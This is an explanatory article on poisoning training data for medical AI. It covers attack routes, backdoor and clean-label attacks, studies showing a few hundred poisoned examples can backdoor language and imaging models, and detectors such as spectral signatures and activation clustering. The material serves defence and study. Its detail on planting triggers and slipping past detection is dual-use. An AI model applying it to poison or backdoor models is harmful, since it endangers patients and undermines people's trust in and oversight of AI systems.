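# Poisoned training examples in medical AI: detection, removal and tracing to their source

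## What a poisoned training example is

Medical AI models learn from examples, such as X-rays labelled with a diagnosis, patient records with their outcomes, and passages of medical text. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting some of these examples so that the model misbehaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In medicine, training data come from many sources, and a model's errors affect patients.

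Suppose a company wants a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. One hospital rarely has enough varied images, so the company collects them from several. Each image passes through multiple systems and people before the model is trained on it, and most of them could change the image.

### From the scanner to the training set

The X-ray machine sends its image over the hospital network to a picture archive (PACS), and this connection is a weak point. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes a penetration test done with one hospital's permission. The testers waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then put a palm-sized computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive. The computer intercepted the scan of a medical dummy. The scan crossed the network twice, once without encryption, and the testers learned that hospitals do not commonly encrypt this internal traffic. An X-ray machine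 on the same kind of network would have the same problem.

Next, each image needs a diagnosis as its label. Many projects use text-processing software to extract the label from the radiologist's written report (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021, *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*). Others pay people to read the images, usually with one reader per image. Expert radiologists have little time for this, so trainees or automated tools often do it (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020, *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare*). The radiologist who dictated the report, the person who maintains the extraction software and the annotator can all change a label without altering the image.

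The company then pools the images. It may add a public dataset. *Navigating the unseen peril*, an opinion article, warns that a bad actor could taint images in such a set with changes that no one reading the images would see. The company may also start from a model that someone else has trained, or hire a contractor to do all the training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), counts both as entry points for poisoning. A dishonest contractor can train on data that the client never sees.

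Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, see insiders with ordinary access as plausible attackers, including radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators. In one of their scenarios, an insider adds a few hundred altered images to the archive while the hospital is collecting data to retrain its pneumonia model. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of security research on healthcare AI, focus more on outside criminals who exploit unpatched archives and old versions of Windows. They add that insurers may have the strongest financial motive but little access of their own, so they would need a partner. These are judgements of plausibility, and the eight scenarios in Abtahi and colleagues' paper are threat models, not reported incidents.

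Poisoned examples can also enter through health records and text. Patients supply some data themselves, especially in telemedicine, and Chang and colleagues note that a patient might falsify it to move up a surgery waiting list. Abtahi and colleagues describe a more elaborate hypothetical attack, in which 200 to 500 recruits book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. An AI scribe, software that writes up the consultation, accurately transcribes what they say into the health record, and the hospital later trains a model on those records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000, and they give the scenario their lowest confidence rating because it has no precedent.

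### Poison, mistakes and evasion

A poisoned example is a training example that somebody inserted or altered on purpose so that the model trained on it misbehaves. An honest label error can look the same but is accidental, as when a tired radiologist misses a faint pneumonia and the image enters the training set as "clear". Clinical data contain many such errors, so deliberate wrong labels would be mixed in with accidental ones. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which agreement between readers, measured by κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 depending on the finding. In another study they cite, radiologists reached consensus on 41.8% of readings at first and on 96.8% after adjudication.

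An evasion example is an input that somebody alters when the finished model is in use. An attacker might change a few pixels in one patient's X-ray so that the model misses the pneumonia. Deleting that image ends the attack, because the model never changed. A poisoned image changes the model's parameters during training, so deleting it afterwards does not undo the attack. Chang and colleagues found that 43.8% of the studies they surveyed on the security of healthcare AI focused on evasion.

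The phrase "adversarial training examples" obscures this distinction, because writers use it for both an attack and a defence. An adversarial example usually means an input with a small change that makes a model err. In *adversarial training*, the developer generates such inputs, labels them correctly and trains the model on them so that it learns to resist evasion. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses this defence, adding the altered X-rays to the training set and retraining the classifier.

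Yet the same kind of image can poison a training set, as Fowl, Chiang and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) using CIFAR-10, a set of small, non-medical photographs of everyday subjects. They altered every training image by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale and kept the original labels. A standard network classified 94.56% of unseen images correctly when trained on the clean images, but only 6.25% when trained on the altered ones, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by only about four points, to 90.52%. Fowl and colleagues conclude that the alterations carry real features of the wrong class, so the images affect the network as mislabelled data would, even though a human would see nothing wrong.

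So adversarial training and poisoning can both involve training on altered images with correct labels. Adversarial training recomputes the alterations as the model changes, which forces the model to give the right answer everywhere in a small neighbourhood around each image, whereas a poisoner computes them once and the victim's model only fits those fixed images. Adversarial training is a defence against evasion, and it does not reliably remove existing poison. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which hidden behaviours in a language model survived adversarial training.

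### What the attacker wants

Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning by its aim. *Indiscriminate* poison lowers accuracy across the board. They write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another, here slightly simplified:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(V,\theta^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\theta)$$

The lower problem is ordinary training, in which the developer looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest error L on the clean data D together with the poisoned examples D_p. In the upper problem, the attacker picks the alterations δ so that the trained model makes the largest possible error on clean validation images V. For a neural network, nobody can solve this exactly, because each trial alteration would mean repeating the whole training run, so attackers use approximations. The attack would make our pneumonia model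 inaccurate in general. NIST observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches this.

*Targeted* poison is meant to change the model's output on particular inputs, such as one patient's X-rays, and not on others, so overall accuracy hardly changes. A variant targets a whole subpopulation, such as women over seventy. NIST is much less optimistic here. It calls targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against and cites an impossibility result for the subpopulation variant. Qayyum and colleagues describe attacks of this kind on six conventional models for diagnosing an underactive thyroid, in which the attacker aimed to prevent the diagnosis.

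A *backdoor* is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a phrase or some other feature. BadNets, the 2017 paper that introduced the attack, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class, and the network learned to associate the patch with that class. Chang and colleagues list a later study that did this to a classifier of several chest diseases.

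NIST points out that a backdoor attacker must control some of the data at the time of use as well as during training, because somebody has to put the trigger into the patient's image. The other attacks avoid this practical difficulty. It is less of an obstacle if the trigger is something patients already have. Abtahi and colleagues worry about triggers that correlate with protected characteristics such as ethnicity. The backdoor would then activate without anyone adding a trigger, and the failures would look like the familiar bias of medical AI.

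### Wrong labels and correct ones

The simplest kind of poisoning, label flipping, changes only the label. A BadNets-style attack changes both the image and the label, and a careful reviewer who compares the two will see that they disagree. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker alters the image slightly but leaves it with a label that a human reviewer would accept.

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's *representation* at that layer. Images that the network treats as similar have representations that lie close together. The last layer draws a boundary between the representations it labels "pneumonia" and those it labels "clear".

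Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a certain patient's X-ray "clear" although the patient has pneumonia. He takes a healthy person's X-ray and adjusts its pixels, by amounts too small to notice, until the model's representation of it almost matches that of the patient's X-ray. The radiologist sees healthy lungs and correctly labels the altered image "clear". Training on this image shifts the model's decision boundary so that it also classifies the patient's X-ray as clear. Researchers call this feature collision. It suits cases where the developer retrains only the last part of somebody else's network, because the representations then stay where the attacker expects them. NIST notes that researchers have tested nearly all such targeted attacks only on images, and that clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples than the wrong-label kind. Clean-label backdoors are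 more realistic, however, since an attacker who can submit images often has no control over the labels.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

An annotator might sincerely believe that faint shadows in old people's lungs are a normal part of ageing, and mark several hundred pneumonias as clear. The resulting files could be identical to those from a label-flipping attack on elderly patients, and could do the same harm. By the definition this is still an honest error, because the annotator was trying to get the labels right, but nobody could tell that from the images and labels alone. Investigators can also mistake an attack for something innocent, and Abtahi and colleagues expect them to lose months by attributing real poisoning to known health disparities.

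Suppose a scanner leaves a faint line in one corner of every image, at a hospital that treats unusually many pneumonia patients. The model may learn that the line means pneumonia. Kulkarni and colleagues report a real case close to this, in which a pneumonia model trained on data from two hospitals used the difference in how common the disease was at each. They also cite work in which careful image processing failed to remove the mark of individual scanners. The line is not poison, because nobody planted it, but the model responds to it much as it would to a trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already there. Its example comes from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, where a tennis ball works as a natural trigger although nobody tampered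 with the data. If somebody discovered the scanner line and drew it onto another patient's X-ray, that would be evasion rather than poisoning, because the training data would be unchanged.

The third case is a clinic that enters billing codes for treatments it never gave. Chang and colleagues mention a US prosecution of 193 defendants, 76 of them medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The clinic enters the false codes deliberately, and a model trained on the records will learn from them. But the clinic enters them to get paid, and the damage to the model is a side effect, so the records are fraudulent but not poisoned. They would be poisoned if the clinic had entered the codes to teach an insurer's model that such claims are normal.

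Whether an example counts as poison therefore depends on intent. Software can't detect intent by examining data or models, but it can find examples that look odd or do harm. A developer would want to know about the sincere annotator's labels and the false billing codes even if they aren't poison.

### Gradients and federated learning

During training, the computer repeatedly measures the model's error on a few examples and calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect that error. The resulting numbers, one per parameter, are the *gradient*. The computer then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A poisoned example affects the model through the gradients it contributes. Gradients also contain information about the examples that produced them, which is why some researchers try to reconstruct inputs from them.

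*Federated learning* lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. Privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR and the American HIPAA make pooling difficult. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' records and returns only the update, which is the change in the parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging, and starts the next round. Keeping the records at each hospital protects them from outsiders, but it also hides them from anyone looking for poisoned examples. A dishonest hospital can train on poisoned examples, or it can tamper with the update directly, which is called *model poisoning* and leaves no poisoned example to find.

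### Measuring an attack and a detector

Researchers measure a backdoor attack with two numbers. *Clean accuracy* is the share of untouched test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a typical set-up. The trigger is a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner, and 5%, 10% or 20% of the training set is poisoned. The experimenters keep one test set clean and stamp the square onto the images in the other. The stamped set excludes images from the target class, because they would count as successes with or without the trigger.

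A dangerous backdoor scores high on both clean accuracy and attack success, since the model needs good clean accuracy to pass its acceptance test. *Secure yet fragile* reports both measures for federated models on public sets of small medical images. With plain averaging of the updates, attack success reached 99.93% on one set and 100% on another. A variant called FedPer had 0% attack success on a third set but was still highly vulnerable on one of the others, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

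Methods that look for poison need different measures. Imagine that the company has 10,000 X-rays, 100 of them poisoned, and runs a detector that flags 250:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 170 | 9,730 | 9,900 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean images that it flags, here 170 of 9,900, or 1.7%. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, here 80 of 250, or 32%. Accuracy would be misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the images correctly, more than this detector's 98.1%.

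Precision also falls as poisoned images become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 images were poisoned, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 8 of them along with about 170 clean ones, a precision of roughly 4%. The 20 poisoned images missed in the table may also be enough to keep a backdoor working.

Most detectors give each example a suspicion score, and the user chooses the cutoff. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all cutoffs. It equals the chance that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one, with ties counting half. If two poisoned images score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that AUROC can make a classifier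 look better than it is when one class is rare, and prefer precision-recall curves in that case. Poisoned examples are nearly always the rare class, so a detector with a high AUROC may still flag mostly clean X-rays.

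## How few poisoned examples can corrupt a clinical model

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a healthcare model whatever the size of its training set, typically with an attack success rate of 60% or more. They reject the view that an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, which is how security researchers usually give the size of an attack. If the share is what matters, a bigger dataset is safer because an attacker has to corrupt more examples.

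Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned examples matters most for large datasets. Suppose poisoning 250 of a model's 5,000 training X-rays (5%) is enough to plant a backdoor. If the share is fixed, the same attack on a million images would take 50,000 poisoned ones, far more than one technician could plausibly slip into an archive. If the number is fixed, it would still take 250, or 0.025% of the data.

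### What the review found and what it estimated

Abtahi and colleagues took their figures from published laboratory experiments, without running any attacks themselves, and summarised them in a table by type of model. For convolutional networks, a common design for reading X-rays, the table lists success rates of 70% to 95% for attacks using 100 to 500 poisoned images in training sets of 10,000 to a million. They describe the experiments as benchmarks on variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, neither of them medical, plus "some medical imaging datasets".

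Some of the table's citations poorly match the numbers beside them. The row on vision transformers, a type of image model, cites a 2018 paper that predates them. The row on language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters cites a 2023 study of instruction tuning, but the row's model sizes and document counts match a different experiment, by Souly and colleagues, described below. A supplement lists further references, so the ranges may have better support than the table suggests. Still, they roughly summarize mostly non-medical work and can't be treated as measurements on clinical systems.

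The estimates of detection delay have a weaker basis. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack. Elsewhere in the paper they give a range of 6 to 24 months, and 3 to 5 years for a system that allocates donor organs. They had no real attacks to time, and they attribute these figures to expert judgement in their note on methods but list them as empirical in their summary of findings. They do give good reasons to expect a long delay: the failures could resemble known health disparities, privacy law discourages analysis across patients, and transplant outcomes take years to appear. But we can't tell from these reasons whether the delay would be six months or three years.

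The paper's opening case is also imaginary. In it, an insider adds about 250 images to a set of a million, and a radiology model starts to miss early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. The best evidence on whether 250 images could do this comes from language models.

### The experiments on language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Following normal practice, they used more text for larger models, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

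Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The result changed little between the 600-million-parameter model, where the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model, where their share was about 22 times smaller, at 0.00016%.

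They then tried a different backdoor, whose trigger makes a model switch from English to German. This time they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on.

The third set of experiments concerned fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which a developer adapts a trained model to a particular use. This is closer to what a hospital would do with a model it had bought. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available model, with poisoned examples that taught it to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

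$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 needs only about three more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other functions could fit the same data, so the exact equation deserves little trust, but the experiments themselves clearly show that the success rate depends only weakly on *n*.

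The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. One of these settings, the learning rate, controls the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. When the experimenters cut it to a sixteenth in a test with GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore nearly constant only if the developer trains in the same way each time, and an attacker who doesn't know the settings can't know how many poisoned examples are needed.

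### Whether the result carries over to medicine

None of these experiments used medical data, and all of them planted simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. They also did not show that an attack can survive the whole process of building a commercial model. When they imitated the safety training that usually follows pretraining, the German backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model almost disappeared. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that some healthcare models have more than 100 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes tested.

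Knowing why clean data fail to dilute the poison would help in judging whether the count would matter for X-rays. Abtahi and colleagues point to repetition. A developer usually trains on the full dataset three to five times, so 250 poisoned images produce 750 to 1,250 exposures. But the clean images repeat just as often, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that larger models learn from fewer examples.

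Another likely reason is that an artificial trigger never occurs in clean data. A million clean X-rays without a white square in the corner contain no evidence about how to label an X-ray with one, so they don't contradict the poisoned examples. If this is right, the success of backdoors with artificial triggers should depend on the number of poisoned examples in images much as it does in text.

It also suggests that the claim should fail when the trigger is something patients already have, such as a demographic characteristic, because the clean data then conflict with the poisoned examples. A set of a million X-rays may contain thousands of correctly labelled pneumonias from the targeted group, and 250 false "clear" labels would have to compete with them. The number needed should then grow with the dataset. In some scenarios, Abtahi and colleagues expect a few hundred images to make a model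 fail one demographic group, but that may be too few, because the experiments behind their count mostly used triggers absent from clean data.

A document falsely claiming that a common drug is harmless in pregnancy competes with all the accurate text about that drug in the training data. A rare disease may be an easier target because less has been written about it. An experiment on medical text found harm when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training tokens, but this is a proportion and doesn't show that a fixed number of documents would work in a corpus of any size.

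Some results outside medicine also suggest that no single number works as a threshold. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, a 2025 study of poisoned texts with correct labels, reports that attacks almost always succeeded on film reviews with 1% to 2% of the training set poisoned, but only about 60% of the time on a hate-speech dataset with 10% poisoned.

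Clean accuracy in that study stayed near 90% at every poisoning level. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that handle both images and text, image triggers that worked poorly with 1% of the data poisoned worked consistently at about 5%. Raising the poisoned share of a fixed dataset also raises the number of poisoned examples, so this result fits either view, but it shows that some triggers need several times as many poisoned examples as others.

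### Attacks on medical images and health records

Three studies measured poisoning on medical data. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) attacked a skin-lesion classifier. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) attacked four models that others had pretrained on medical images and text. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) attacked models that use intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital.

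| Study | Data | Poisoned share | Attack success | Effect on clean performance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 25,331 skin images | 10% | 99.53% | Accuracy 85.43%, against 86.15% without the attack |
| Khan and colleagues | Six X-ray and pathology datasets, 32 training images per class | 5% | 82% to 100% | Accuracy fell by at most 3 points in 11 of 12 tests |
| Joe and colleagues | MIMIC-III intensive-care records | 0.4% (linear model) | 98% | Area under the precision-recall curve about 0.01 lower on average |

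The skin-lesion attack is the oldest of the three and used the most poison. Its trigger subtly changes the overall tones of an image but leaves the shapes in place, so a doctor would see the same lesion. The model classified triggered images as actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, whatever they showed. Feng and colleagues trained on two-thirds of the images at a time, so 10% means roughly 1,700 poisoned images, well above the 100 to 500 in the review. They did not need to keep the number low, because the attacker in their set-up also controlled how the model was trained. For outlining kidney tumours, they poisoned 30% of the training examples.

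Khan and colleagues left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a *prompt*, a small set of numbers that the model combines with the name of each diagnosis. With 32 images per class, a task with two diagnoses has 64 training images, so poisoning 5% of them means poisoning about three. An attack can therefore work with far fewer than a few hundred poisoned images. However, the attacker here trains the prompt and gives it to the victim, which requires much more control than a radiology technician has.

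Their comparison of attacks is more informative about how many poisoned examples are needed. In the same few-image setting, an ordinary BadNets patch succeeded on 94% to 100% of triggered X-rays with one model, BioMedCLIP, but on only 28% to 51% with another, MedCLIP, using the same three datasets. With a third model and a set of bowel-cancer tissue images, it succeeded on 15%. Success varied widely with the choice of model, even though the amount of poisoned data stayed the same. The stronger attack caused a large loss of clean accuracy only once, also with MedCLIP. Accuracy on one X-ray set was 47.2%, against 58.5% for a clean prompt, a drop that a careful developer would probably have noticed.

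In the health-record attack, Joe and colleagues used a pattern of empty cells as the trigger, so the attack needs no strange values. They made the pattern resemble those in genuine records. Intensive-care staff can't measure everything every hour, and on average 57% of the cells in these records are empty. Many models receive a list of which cells are empty as an extra input, because it improves their predictions. The attack reached 98% success with 0.4% of the data poisoned, while an earlier attack that altered the measurements themselves needed 3% to do the same.

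MIMIC-III contains 61,293 hospital stays, so 0.4% of the training set was at most about 245 records, which is consistent with a few hundred examples being enough. With 2% poisoned, all four types of model did worse on triggered records than random guessing would. The attack works only if the model uses the list of empty cells and somebody reproduces the pattern in the patient's record when the model is in use. When the aim was to make dying patients look like survivors, poisoning 5% of the data also damaged performance on clean records, because deaths were only 13.5% of the training set and the attack used up many of them.

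All three studies set the amount of poisoned data as a share of the dataset, so they can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters in medicine. That would take an experiment like the one on language models, with the same 250 poisoned X-rays added to training sets of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 images. For now, it is sensible to assume that the number matters for artificial triggers, and this is also the safer assumption for developers to plan around.

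### What a detector has to cope with

Ordinary validation will not reveal most of these attacks. In the skin-lesion experiment, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.72 points. On a test set of 1,000 images, an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a hospital could not tell that fall from chance. Holding back part of the training pool for testing doesn't help either. If 0.025% of the pool is poisoned, 1,000 held-back images have only a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Any poisoned image they do include carries the attacker's label, so the backdoored model's answer matches the label and counts as correct.

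The developer therefore has to look for the poison itself, and the poisoned share of the dataset greatly affects how hard that is, even if only the count matters to the attacker. Suppose the detector from the earlier worked example, with 80% recall and a 1.7% false-positive rate, has to find 250 poisoned images. In a set of 5,000, it flags 200 of them along with about 80 clean images, so most of its warnings are right. In a set of a million, it still flags 200 poisoned images, but also about 17,000 clean ones, and a radiologist spending a minute on each flagged image would need nearly 290 hours to check them all.

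Checking each contributor's data separately could make detection easier. Abtahi and colleagues describe 250 poisoned images from one of 50 hospitals that each supply 20,000, and call them invisible to statistical anomaly detection. But the poisoned images make up 1.25% of that hospital's images. The detector would flag about 540 images there and about 340 at each of the others, which is a large difference if the hospitals are otherwise alike. Real hospitals, though, have different scanners and patients, so their false-positive rates would differ, and a hospital with an unusual scanner and no poisoned images might have more images flagged than the hospital with the poisoned ones.

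The detector would also leave 50 poisoned images in the training set. In the pretraining experiments, even 100 poisoned documents failed to corrupt the model, but in the fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, as few as 50 poisoned examples were sometimes enough. A developer who doesn't know which result applies to an X-ray model can't assume that removing 80% of the poisoned images has made it safe.

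## Finding poisoned examples inside the trained model's representations

One way to find poisoned X-rays is to train a model on the whole suspect collection and then examine the representations it computes for those images. The developer uses this model only to sort the data and trains the final model afterwards. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues) each proposed a detector of this kind, and researchers now routinely use both as baselines for new detectors.

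### Why a backdoor leaves a trace

Suppose an insider stamps a small white square onto pneumonia X-rays and labels them "clear". The images labeled "clear" now include both healthy lungs and diseased lungs with a square. The model learns to give both the same label, but using different features. Chen and colleagues therefore expected the model's representations of the stamped images to lie apart from those of the healthy ones.

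Tran and colleagues argue that the gap should be large because the square alone is enough to predict the label, so training favours representations that amplify it. In the raw pixels, the square is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between patients.

Both teams checked that their methods needed the model's representations rather than the raw images. Tran and colleagues ran their detector on the pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs and found the signal too weak. Chen and colleagues used handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned. Sorting the raw images into two groups separated poisoned from clean with 58.6% accuracy, while sorting the representations from the network's last hidden layer reached 99.97%.

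### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' detector looks for the direction in which the representations of one class vary most, because a distinct group of poisoned images stretches the class in that direction. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole collection.
2. Take all the images with one label, such as "clear", and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each image at a late layer.
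3. Compute the average representation R̂ and subtract it from each one. This centres the class on zero.
4. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the centred representations spread out most. In linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
5. Score each image by the square of its position along v:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

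6. Do the same for every other label, delete the highest-scoring images in each class and retrain from scratch.

Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose eight images carry the label "clear" and two of them are poisoned:

| Images | Representations | After subtracting the average, (4, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Clean | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | (−3, 2) and (−3, −2) | 9 |
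| Clean | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Clean | (3, 2) and (3, −2) | (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) | 1 |
| Poisoned | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | (6, 1) and (6, −1) | 36 |

The squares of the centred first coordinates add up to 100, and those of the second coordinates add up to 20. The points also lie symmetrically above and below the horizontal axis, so the direction of greatest spread is horizontal and v = (1, 0). Each score is therefore the square of the first centred coordinate, and the two poisoned images score four times as high as any clean one.

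The developer has to decide how many images to delete. Tran and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and delete 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of two, the developer would delete three images here, the two poisoned ones and one of the clean ones that score 9.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each class had 5,000 images, and Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned ones to the target class. In most tests, fewer than ten poisoned images survived the deletion, and often none did. In the worst case 57 of 250 survived, but the backdoor still disappeared. The retrained network gave the attacker's label to 2.0% of triggered images, down from 74.2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. However, the method also deletes many clean images. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes,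 and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is guaranteed to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean and of the poisoned representations in any direction. The two groups are separable if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. For a class with 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. If 250 of 500,000 X-rays labelled "clear" are poisoned, the share is 0.05% and the required distance grows to about 110σ. The condition is therefore hardest to meet in large datasets, where a few hundred poisoned images are also hardest to find by other means. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the detector may still work at smaller distances.

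### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' detector splits each class into two groups and asks whether one of them looks like poison. It also starts with a network trained on the suspect data:

1. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training image, and separate the images by label.
2. Reduce each representation to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are thousands.
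3. Split each class in two with *k-means*. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
4. Decide whether either group is poison.

In the toy example, k-means groups the six clean points around a centre at (2, 0) and the two poisoned points around a centre at (10, 0). The smaller group is 25% of the class, so a rule that flags any group of 35% or less flags both poisoned images and no clean ones.

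The last step is the difficult one, because k-means always returns two groups, whether or not the class contains poison. Comparing the groups' sizes is the test that takes the least computation. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes often split roughly in half, but in the worst cases they split 70 to 30, so a rule that flags any group smaller than 35% of its class would flag 30% of a clean class. A second test, the *silhouette score*, measures how much better two groups describe the points than one. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and all clean ones at most 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

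The best test in Chen and colleagues' experiments required more computing. The developer removes the suspect group, trains a new network without it, and uses that network to classify the removed images. The new network would mostly classify stamped pneumonia images as "pneumonia", because it never learned the trigger, and would classify images of healthy lungs as "clear". This test correctly identified the poisoned and clean groups in all of their experiments on digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In nearly all of these experiments, the poison made up between 9% and 33% of the affected class, far more than 0.05%.

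### A test on chest X-rays

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, a September preprint, Tamang (2026) tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of small chest X-rays labeled "pneumonia" or "normal". The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square near the bottom-right corner. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set by adding the trigger to images from other classes and relabeling them as the target class, which was "normal" for the X-rays. Each combination of dataset and poisoning rate was run five times with different random seeds, for a total of 40 runs.

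Tamang also combined the detectors into a *fused score*, which is the average of an image's clustering flag (0 or 1) and the percentile rank of its spectral score within its class (from 0 to 1). Clustering flags the smaller group only if that group makes up at most 35% of the class.

| Dataset | Poisoned share of whole set | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success | Clustering recall | Spectral AUROC | Fused AUROC |
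|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 27.9% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, clustering found nearly all the poisoned images, and it flagged none of the 4,708 images in the clean control runs. The spectral detector's AUROC falls as the poison increases, probably because of the percentile ranks rather than weaker detection. Images are ranked within their own class, so even a class without any poison has a top 10%, and the highest-scoring clean pneumonia images rank alongside the poisoned ones. Even if the spectral scores separated poisoned from clean images perfectly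 within the "normal" class, the class sizes would limit the AUROC to 0.986 at 1% poisoning, 0.941 at 5% and 0.900 at 10%. Tamang measured 0.894 at 10% and almost exactly the limit at 1% and 5%.

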